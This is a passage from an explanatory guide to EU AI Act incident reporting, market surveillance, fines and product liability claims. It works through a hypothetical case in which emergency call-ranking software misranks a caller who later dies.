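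Under Article 75(1a), added by the 2026 amendments, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to that office. These systems include many whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, an AI laboratory that sold call-ranking software based on its own model would report a death to the AI Office, while a start-up that sold such software using the same model would report such a death to the national authority.

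The AI Office must promptly forward the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an Irish provider's software contributes to a death in Slovakia, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Slovak one. The Slovak authority should still learn of the death from the dispatch centre, if the centre fulfils its own duty.

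Providers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report incidents involving the models themselves. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Where other reporting laws apply

Many companies already have to report failures under other EU laws, so Article 73 includes exemptions so that they need not report the same event twice. The exemptions do not cover infringements of fundamental rights, because the other laws rarely require companies to report those.

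| System | Other reporting rules | What remains to report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and their safety components | Medical device regulations | Infringements of fundamental rights |
| Annex III systems for critical infrastructure | Rules on critical entities and cybersecurity (CER and NIS2 Directives) | According to the draft, only infringements of fundamental rights |
| Credit scoring and insurance systems of financial entities | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | According to the draft, only infringements of fundamental rights |
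| Lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | The product's own legislation | All serious incidents, so some may need two reports |
| Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | The product's own legislation | Nothing |

If the call software were a medical device, the provider would report a caller's death under the medical device rules, not the AI Act. The authority responsible for AI might then hear of the death late or not at all.

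Under Article 73(9), the exemption for critical infrastructure applies only to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties. A power company usually is, but a small firm that sells it AI software may not be. The draft guidance exempts all Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, whoever provides them. Yet it also explains at length when a provider has to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Under the broad exemption, that deadline would hardly ever apply to the systems most likely to cause such a disruption. The Act's narrower wording makes more sense, and the final guidance should follow it.

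A single incident may require separate reports under several laws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If a hacker breaks into the call software and moves callers to the end of the queue, the provider may have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act, any death under the AI Act and any leak of recordings under the GDPR. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties fit together. Its draft also needs updating, because it still treats machinery as a Section A product and does not mention the new route to the AI Office.

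### One fatal call, day by day

Suppose the woman who called with chest pain on 10 January 2028 died the next day. The software had classed her as non-urgent because the centre had raised the alarm threshold to 0.08.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Duty under the Act or the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 January | The software ranks the call, and the operator confirms the ranking after four seconds | The system logs both events |
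| Tuesday 11 January | The woman dies in hospital | No deadline starts, because neither the centre nor the provider knows |
| Monday 17 January | A cardiologist asks the centre why the ambulance took so long, and a supervisor finds the log entry | The centre must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours |
| Tuesday 18 January | The centre informs the provider and then the authority | The provider's ten days begin |
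| Wednesday 19 January | The provider suspects a link and sends a first report with the facts it has | The report may be incomplete |
| Wednesday 26 January | The authority has taken its first measures | Seven days after the report |
| Friday 28 January | – | Last possible day for the provider's report |
| February | The provider finishes its investigation and sends the complete report | Article 73 sets no date |

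The rules are weakest in the six days between the death and the cardiologist's call. The reporting deadlines depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that knows less can wait longer. Without the cardiologist, the death might never have been reported. Article 72 partly counteracts this, because a provider that never asks hospitals for outcomes may be neglecting its duty to collect data actively.

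The ten days might also begin a day earlier, because Article 73(4) counts them from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This probably refers to cases where the deployer has to report in the provider's place, but a careful provider would assume that the centre's knowledge counts and report by 27 January. If the provider does not respond within the 24 hours that the draft allows, the centre has to take over the provider's duties. A centre that calls a small software company on a Saturday morning could therefore, by Sunday, be responsible for the report and for investigating software that it cannot examine. Providers should offer an emergency contact.

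After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates, changes to settings and modified log files as such changes. The provider may therefore run the woman's recording through an untouched copy of version 1.0.2, but it should not retrain the software before investigating.

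By reporting early, the provider can comply with this ban on alterations and still protect other callers, because it only has to inform the authority, not wait for permission. As long as the threshold stays at 0.08, the software may miss the next heart attack too. On 19 January the provider can save a copy of the software and its settings, send the first report and have the centre restore the old threshold within the hour. If it waited until the last day to report, it would have to either break the rule or leave the threshold at 0.08 for another nine days, in which the centre receives about 49 life-threatening calls.

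The authority has a similar problem, because its seven days probably start with the incomplete report. By 26 January, it may not know whether the threshold, the woman's accent or the operator's exhaustion mattered most. It can still ask whether other centres have raised their thresholds, and it can have the provider warn them. Under the draft, the provider should answer the authority's questions within 24 hours.

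Article 73 requires reports to authorities, but nobody in this procedure has to tell the woman's family, and relatives have no right under the article to see the reports or learn that they exist. By February, the authority could have a complete account of the ranking, the changed threshold and the four-second review while the family still believes that the ambulance was stuck in traffic.

### How many incidents go unreported

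Reporting duties for AI are too new for us to know how well companies comply. In July 2025, only the EU and China had incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Medicine has much more experience with such duties, and most of it is discouraging.

In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1 percent of the problems with medical devices in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration. The more serious a problem was, the less likely it was to be reported to the regulator. Hospitals had no federal duty to report these problems until Congress introduced one in 1990. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries on the underreporting of medicines' side effects. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported, and the median was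 still 85 percent in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

At rates like these, the authority would learn of very few deaths linked to the call software. If it received reports on 1 percent of the 12 deaths a year among missed callers, it would hear of one death in about eight years. At 6 percent, it would hear of roughly two in three years. The rate under the AI Act should be higher, because reporting is mandatory and the authorities can seek fines. Deaths are also harder to overlook than a rash or a faulty pump. But a doctor who treats a heart attack after a delay may not know that software had ranked the call, whereas a doctor who sees a rash knows which drug the patient took.

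AI incident databases cannot fill this gap. Stanford University's annual AI Index used one of them to count 233 incidents worldwide in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The database relies largely on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater media interest. It mostly contains events that somebody recognised as involving AI and thought worth writing about, so a dispatch centre with 40 missed emergencies a year might never appear in it. Since nobody knows how many incidents occurred in total, the count cannot show what share went unreported.

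Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. A report can lead to an inspection, and a family's lawyer may later try to obtain the report. The centre may have to report a death that its own staffing helped to cause. Aviation has reduced this problem by protecting people from punishment when they report honest mistakes, but Article 73 offers no comparable protection.

An authority can check companies' reporting by comparing the number of reports with the provider's own documents. At the promised miss rate of 2 percent, the software would miss about 40 emergencies a year at the dispatch centre. If the provider has sold it to five such centres and reports no serious incident in a year, either the software is far better than promised or nobody is following up on the calls.

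## How authorities hold companies to these duties

Once the authority knows how the software and the operator handled the fatal call, it can act, even though the Act gives the woman's family no claim. Under the Act, the provider is responsible for the software and must write down its reasons in advance, so an official can compare them with what the software did.

### Who checks a system before sale

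Before the first sale, the provider must complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies and attach the CE mark. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing. It therefore cannot avoid that responsibility by telling the authority that a subcontractor was in charge of testing.

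The company itself assesses the call software. It checks its quality management, meaning its written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring products. It also checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Some other systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

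| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
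| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own legislation requires, often a notified body |

Providers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess their own systems until the standards for those systems are ready. The 2026 amendments also settled that the provider of a system that falls under both annexes follows the procedure for the product. If the call software were a medical device that needed outside assessment, a notified body would therefore examine it.

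Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for these products start just six months after that deadline, so a backlog of applications could delay sales.

### From a request for documents to a ban

For most Annex III systems, the market surveillance authority is the first outsider with the power to examine the provider's work. It would probably start by asking the software company for its risk assessment, test results and logs. Under Article 74, the provider must also give the authority full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its task. An official could use the test data to check whether the software really missed only 10 percent of life-threatening calls from people who speak the local language poorly. The European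 Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* adds that authorities can monitor systems remotely and propose joint investigations with the Commission.

An authority can get access to source code only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that tests and documents are not enough. This limit matters less for software that learns from data, because the source code does not contain the learned numbers that produced the score of 0.06. An official would find out more by testing version 1.0.2 with new recordings. Article 74 does not expressly mention the trained model, but general EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain samples of a product.

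If the software presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, which is enough time to restore an earlier version but not to retrain and retest a model. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the software in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. Unless one of them objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the software too.

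Article 82 lets an authority order a provider to take measures when the provider's high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people. Under Article 80, the authority can also examine a system that the provider treated as exempt from the high-risk duties, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets maximum fines as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except when the fine is for a banned practice. The table applies these rules to three invented companies.

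| Breach | General ceiling | Small company, €8 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €560,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €240,000 | €3 million | €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €80,000 | €1 million | €20 million |

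The change reduced the mid-cap's maximum fine for a poor risk assessment from €15 million to €3 million. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as the number of people affected, the damage they suffered and what the company did to mitigate it. A provider that compensates a family voluntarily could therefore argue for a lower fine. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, so the dispatch centre might not be fined even if it ignored its duties.

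The €15 million or 3 percent ceiling applies to the duties listed in Article 99(4), which do not include monitoring under Article 72 or incident reporting under Article 73. An authority can enforce these two duties indirectly, because Article 17 on quality management requires a provider to set up and maintain a monitoring system and to have procedures for reporting incidents. A provider that never asks hospitals for outcomes therefore probably breaches Article 17. It is less clear that a provider with a good reporting procedure breaches it by failing to report one death, though the authority could argue that a procedure nobody follows does not count. If that argument fails, the penalty depends on national law, because member states must penalise every infringement of the Act but may set their own ceilings for duties not on the list.

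Oddly, the list includes the deployer's duty to inform others of a serious incident, because that duty is part of Article 26. If the dispatch centre were a private company, the authority could fine it directly for failing to inform them, but might have to take the indirect route against the provider, which has the main duty to report.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises alone

By contrast, Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for any breach of the Act, including breaches that Article 99(4) does not list, up to the same ceiling. If an AI laboratory and a start-up each concealed a death linked to their call software, the laboratory would be easier to fine because the AI Office supervises it.

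Since July 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or its group, and AI systems in very large online platforms or search engines. Providers of these systems report serious incidents to the Office. National authorities normally remain responsible for systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, even when the provider also developed the model.

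The AI Office's exclusive power covers providers, but it covers deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If an AI laboratory had supplied the call software, the AI Office would examine the laboratory, while the national authority would examine the dispatch centre and its decision to raise the threshold. The national authority could ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A log kept for six months could be close to deletion by then. As soon as it receives such a request, the AI Office should therefore use its power to order companies to preserve data.

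The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. If a company does not cooperate, it can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. The procedure is still not final. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published on 19 November 2026, responds to draft rules on access to files and time limits.

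The AI Office may accept binding commitments from the provider and close the case without establishing a breach. That can protect future callers faster, but it leaves a family without an official finding that the provider broke the law.

### Complaints and explanations

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, whether or not the breach harmed them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has set up an online complaint tool and a separate whistleblower channel for reports about companies the AI Office supervises.

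The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the person who complained to an investigation or a reasoned decision. The woman's family could give the AI authority valuable information, and the Act would not require the authority to contact them again. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can go to court if a data protection authority does not deal with their complaint.

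Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

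A caller who survived a heart attack after a long wait could probably use this right. The dispatch centre would have to tell her that software had ranked her call as non-urgent and that an operator had confirmed the ranking. It would not have to give her the log or explain how the model arrived at 0.06. It is less certain that the relatives of a caller who died could use the right, because Article 86 gives it to the person subject to the decision and does not mention relatives.

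### What collective actions can obtain

Consumer organisations can also enforce the Act in court. Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws in the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of many consumers. The 2026 amendments brought this change into force on 27 July 2026, but organisations cannot sue over the duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply.

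An organisation can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop a breach, without proving that any consumer suffered a loss. Article 110 makes it easier to bring claims together but does not create new ones, so an organisation can ask for compensation only where EU or national law already provides for it.

Suppose a bank's credit scoring system breaches the Act, and 3,000 customers each overpay €60 in interest. Hardly anyone would go to court for €60, but a consumer organisation could sue for the full €180,000. The Act would support an order that the bank stop using the system. To get the money back, the organisation would also have to show that the customers have a claim under, for example, contract or discrimination law.

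The directive covers breaches by businesses that harm consumers, so it fits many other high-risk systems badly. A public dispatch centre may not count as a business, and a rejected job applicant may not count as a consumer. The provider of the call software is a business, so an organisation could try to sue it on behalf of callers, although the callers were never the provider's customers. If the organisation sought damages, the claim for each death would still need a basis in product liability or fault law.

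### Who can see the authority's file

By the end of its investigation, the authority may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of its investigations. It must also delete data it no longer needs. A family that asks for the file may therefore receive heavily redacted pages, or find that the most useful data have been deleted. The family may still get part of the file under national laws on access to public documents, because Article 78 does not make every page secret. A court may also order the company to disclose evidence.

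The AI Office's files are even harder to obtain. Under the Act, companies under investigation have access to them, but injured people do not, and the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the Act's purposes. However, it must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the company's name and the decision's main content. A family could cite a published decision in court, but would still have to show that the breach led to the death.

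Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may request information and documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could learn this way that the software misses poor speakers nine times as often as everyone else. If the documents are not enough to establish discrimination, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

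Under the amendment, a rights body can use Article 77 only if there is a market surveillance authority to ask. By June 2026, all 27 member states had named their rights bodies, but six had not named any authority to supervise AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly, and in those six countries these powers could be their only option.

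### How many authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute counted more progress on 17 June:

| Status on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance and notifying authorities both designated | 9 |
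| One designated, or plans announced | 12 |
| Neither designated | 6 |

Germany has since moved into the top row, as its law took effect on 29 July. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the agency will also be the central body for complaints.

But a designated authority may not be operating. The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark as ready because a 2025 law had named its authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may not cover the rules that began to apply that month, which would explain the contradiction.

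Member states also organize supervision differently. Cyprus has put one commissioner in charge, while Ireland has divided the work among 15 existing bodies. Ireland's approach can draw on specialist knowledge, such as a medicines agency's knowledge of hospitals, but a family there must first work out which body to contact.

There is little public information on national authorities' resources. At EU level, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit, which is only part of the office, has 36 staff. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030. It predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until then, which seems plausible. National authorities still have a year before the first high-risk duties start, but they need people who can test a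 model as well as read its documentation.

### Whether public enforcement is enough

Unlike an injured person, an authority can act before anyone is hurt and examine data that a company would never show a customer. It also does not have to prove who died because of the software. If nobody can tell which four of the 12 deaths among missed callers the software caused, no single family may be able to prove its case. The authority can still establish that the provider tested its software badly and order it to improve, which helps all future callers, including those who would never sue.

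For a small company, however, the fines may be too low to deter violations. Suppose the software company has a turnover of €8 million and needs the €500,000-a-year speech component to comply with the Act. The highest possible fine for leaving it out is €240,000. If the authority can examine 60 of 3,000 high-risk systems a year, the chance of an inspection is 2 percent, and the expected fine is at most €4,800 a year.

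Withdrawal is a greater threat. If it cost the company a full year's turnover, saving on the component would stop paying off once the yearly chance of getting caught exceeded about 6 percent. Incident reports and complaints can raise the chance above that level, but only if people file them and the authority has the staff to follow up.

Enforcement is a good way to make software safer, but even perfect enforcement would not compensate a family for funeral costs or lost income. Claims for damages can do that, and they can reinforce enforcement because they cost the company money on top of any fine and give families a reason to look for breaches that an understaffed authority would miss.

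## Claiming compensation for a defective AI product

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the family of the woman who died can sue the software company without showing that it was careless, but they must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. The Directive covers only certain products and losses. Because outsiders may find a defect in AI software almost impossible to prove, it also contains rules on evidence, one of which lets claimants use breaches of the AI Act to support their case.

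### Which products the Directive covers

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive still applied only to products from before that date, so neither law covered a product that first went on sale on 9 December. The European Parliament and Council corrected this in May 2026. The call software went on sale on 3 January 2028, so the Directive covers it.

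Whether software counted as a product was controversial under the old law, according to *Product Risks Today* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. The revised Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or the provider's servers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

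The Directive also excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. The provider might argue that a ranking is only information, but the software produced the ranking by processing a call, and the Directive covers damage that software causes when it runs. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's answers.

An older product can come under the Directive if an update or an AI system's continuous learning modifies it substantially, because it then counts as newly marketed from that moment. The Directive also has no equivalent of the AI Act's exemption for a whole type and model. A copy first supplied in 2027 should therefore fall under the Directive even if the company sold identical copies in 2025.

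### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons have a right to compensation. Others can pursue a person's claim, such as an heir or an insurer that has paid a patient's hospital bill and taken over the patient's rights. National law determines whether relatives can also claim for their own losses.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical expenses, funeral costs and lost income after an injury or death | Yes |
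| Pain and suffering | If national law compensates for it |
| Medically recognised psychological harm, such as a depression that requires therapy | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private purposes | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used only for work | No |
| Cost of restoring deleted family photos | Yes |
| Cost of restoring files used for both work and private purposes | No |
| Leak of a medical record | No, but the GDPR may provide a claim |
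| Rejection of a job applicant because of her ethnicity | No |
| Excess interest because of a wrong credit score | No |
| A company's lost revenue | No |

The Directive sets no minimum or maximum for claims. The old law excluded the first €500 of property damage, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists this exclusion among the rules that disappear.

These exclusions rule out compensation for most of the harm expected from Annex III systems. Software that screens job applicants, scores exams or assesses borrowers rarely injures anyone physically. It can keep people from getting a job or a loan, but the Directive does not treat discrimination or purely financial loss as damage. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the Directive also omits violations of personality rights, and expects national law to fill these gaps. Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More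 Complexity* (2025) counts discrimination and privacy violations among the risks most characteristic of AI. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made claims for them easier to bring. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand are likewise liable for injuries but not for money an agent loses.

The call software misses callers with a poor command of the local language nine times as often as other callers. Such a caller cannot claim compensation under the Directive for this unequal treatment alone. But if she has a heart attack and the software ranks her last, the unequal treatment can help prove that the software was defective.

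### Who has to pay

The software company is liable as the manufacturer, because the Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company is also liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* therefore advises deployers to be careful when they rebrand or modify AI products. A dispatch centre that wrote its own ranking software would also be a manufacturer, even if it never sold the software.

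Suppose the company bought its speech recognition from a supplier, and that component was defective. The family can sue the company, the supplier or both, and each is liable for the full amount. If the company pays, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small software firm when it marketed the component and the company waived this right in the contract. No contract can limit what the family may claim.

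If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the family can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can sue the logistics company that stored and shipped the product, though software rarely involves one. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request.

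The dispatch centre is normally not liable under the Directive, because it only uses the software. If the software was defective, the manufacturer must pay the family in full, even though the centre raised the alarm threshold and the operator confirmed the ranking after four seconds. The manufacturer may then seek a contribution from the centre under national law. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the claim, for example if she had sent an ambulance away.

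The Directive does not require manufacturers to have insurance. A software company with a turnover of €8 million might be unable to pay several large claims. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but they do not have to.

### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The relevant expectation is that of the public at large, not that of the caller or the company's engineers.

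Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so the provider cannot escape liability by writing in the manual that the software may miss heart attacks and that an operator must check every ranking. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration. The provider should have expected that an exhausted operator might confirm a ranking too quickly.

If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account that it failed to do so. The European Parliament and Council give a smoke alarm as an example. Call-ranking software arguably has a similar purpose, since it is meant to get help first to the people in most danger. The provider could reply that the software's purpose is to organise a queue.

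One wrong ranking may not make the software defective. The provider can argue that no dispatcher or program recognises every emergency, and that software which finds 98 percent of them is as safe as the public can expect. It can add that the existence of a better product does not alone prove a defect. If courts accepted this argument, callers whose emergencies the software missed would get nothing from the manufacturer. Rejecting it entirely would make any error by a medical or emergency AI system a defect, even if the system saved many lives overall.

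The 10 percent miss rate for people who speak the local language poorly gives the family a stronger argument. The public can reasonably expect an emergency service to work for tourists and immigrants, and the provider could have measured the difference before the sale. The family could also argue that the software should have warned the centre about the danger of raising the threshold.

One successful claim could help later claimants. For products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Courts could apply the same reasoning to software, since all copies of a given version are identical. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database.

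### Getting the company's evidence

The company holds evidence that the family needs. Under Article 9, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. To meet that test, the family could start with the medical records, the call history on the woman's phone and the dispatch centre's confirmation that software had ranked her call.

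Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026*, a legal guide, lists design documents, source code, training data and test reports among the evidence that a court could order a company to disclose. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form the family can understand. The company may have to compile a new document, such as a table of miss rates by language, from existing data.

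The Directive's disclosure rule applies only once the family has gone to court, so they may have to pay a lawyer before they know whether they have a case. It also covers only the parties to the lawsuit. If the family sues only the software company, the rule does not help them obtain the centre's staff roster or the authority's investigation file. National law may offer ways to get such evidence and may allow disclosure before a lawsuit.

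The company can request evidence too. It would probably ask for the woman's medical history, to find out whether she would have died anyway.

### What a court can presume

Article 10 requires or allows the court to accept certain facts without full proof, unless the defendant disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective | The company withholds its test results |
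| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of this damage | The product was defective | The software misses far more emergencies than the Act's accuracy requirement permits |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective | After an update, the software ranks every call as non-urgent |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | The software cannot recognise heart attacks, and a patient dies after a long wait |
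| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The likely fact that the claimant cannot prove | Nobody can explain the score of 0.06, but tests point to the woman's accent |

The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult suits AI particularly well. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and EU lawmakers expressly wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so Freshfields goes too far in calling this a reversal in practice.

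The Directive does not define "excessive" or give a percentage for "likely". *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the difficulty a claimant must face. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle their meaning.

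### Which breaches of the AI Act help a claimant

A breach of the AI Act can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The claimant must show that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. Lawyers disagree about which of the Act's duties count as such requirements.

Several law firms interpret the presumption broadly. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* and Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* both treat non-compliance with the Act's mandatory safety requirements as grounds for it. Reed Smith points out that lawmakers wanted to strengthen the connection between safety rules and liability, and that they explicitly included products without a legally required logging function.

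Freshfields is more cautious and doubts that breaching a requirement for the company's processes, such as risk management or monitoring, makes a product defective. It distinguishes these from requirements for the product itself, such as accuracy and data quality. However, the same article later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption. The Chambers guide, also written by Freshfields lawyers, adds that breaching a purely formal requirement will typically not be enough.

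The cautious view fits the wording of the Directive, which requires that the product itself breaches the rules. A company can lose its risk file and still sell safe software. But Article 8 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems themselves to comply with a set of requirements that includes risk management. A sensible court would therefore ask whether the breach affected how the software works and whether the duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

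| Duty in the AI Act | Could a breach trigger the presumption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Yes, if the breach relates to the harm | They determine how safely the software works |
| Logging function (Article 12) | Yes | The Directive's recital 46 includes it |
| Quality of training data (Article 10) | Probably | Poor data can lead directly to wrong rankings |
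| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Probably | Users may rely on a system they do not understand |
| Means of human oversight (Article 14) | Probably, though Freshfields doubts it | The provider has to build them into the system or specify them for the deployer |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Disputed | A feasible safety measure may be missing, or only a document |
| Technical documentation, conformity assessment and registration | Doubtful | A product can be safe without them |
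| Keeping logs, monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 19, 72 and 73) | Doubtful | They concern the company's conduct after the sale |
| The deployer's duties (Articles 26 and 27) | No | They are not requirements for the product |

Claimants cannot use a breach, even a serious one, to establish a defect if the rule protects against a different danger from the one that caused the harm. If the call software has a security hole, the provider may have broken Article 15, but the family cannot rely on that breach if no hacker interfered with the woman's call.

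An order from a market surveillance authority does not create a presumption either, although its findings may help the family prove a breach. A breach will be harder to prove if the provider follows harmonised standards, because the AI Act then presumes that it complies. The family can still argue that the software is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

### Defences and control over updates

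Complying with the AI Act excuses the manufacturer only if a legal requirement caused the defect. This will probably be rare, because the Act leaves most design choices to the provider.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence has little value for software, because it does not apply if the defect is due to software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has such control. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to fix a dangerous fault it could have fixed may have to compensate the victims. A manufacturer is not liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the customer failed to install.

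The provider of the call software might use this defence by arguing that the defect arose when the centre raised the threshold. The family could reply that the provider had authorised such changes by including the setting, so the changes remained within its control. The provider would object that making a change possible is not the same as consenting to it. The Directive's recitals draw that distinction for connections to other products, but it is unclear whether it also applies to a setting that the provider itself supplied.

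The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. The defence would not cover the software's language problem, because the provider could have discovered it by testing each group of callers separately. If tests can reveal the fault, it does not matter that nobody can explain an individual score.

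Control over updates also limits this defence, because knowledge gained after the sale can count. Suppose the software has a fault that no known method could detect in January 2028, and researchers publish a suitable test in June 2029. If the provider can still update the software, it can't use the defence against a caller injured in September 2029. The wording is less clear for a caller injured in March 2029, before the test was published, because the provider's control continued after the injury. Courts will probably consider only what was discoverable by the time of the injury, since otherwise any later discovery could defeat the defence.

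Under recital 32 of the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as AI that keeps learning, should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. But the development-risk defence has no exception for such products, so the manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the behaviour. The claimant could reply that the ability to develop it was itself a discoverable defect. The claimant's argument is stronger if the manufacturer set no limits on what the system could learn.

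### The claim over the fatal call

The documents that the AI Act requires would now help the family, if a court orders their disclosure.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file | The provider knew about the 10 percent miss rate and rejected a better speech component | That the language problem affected this call |
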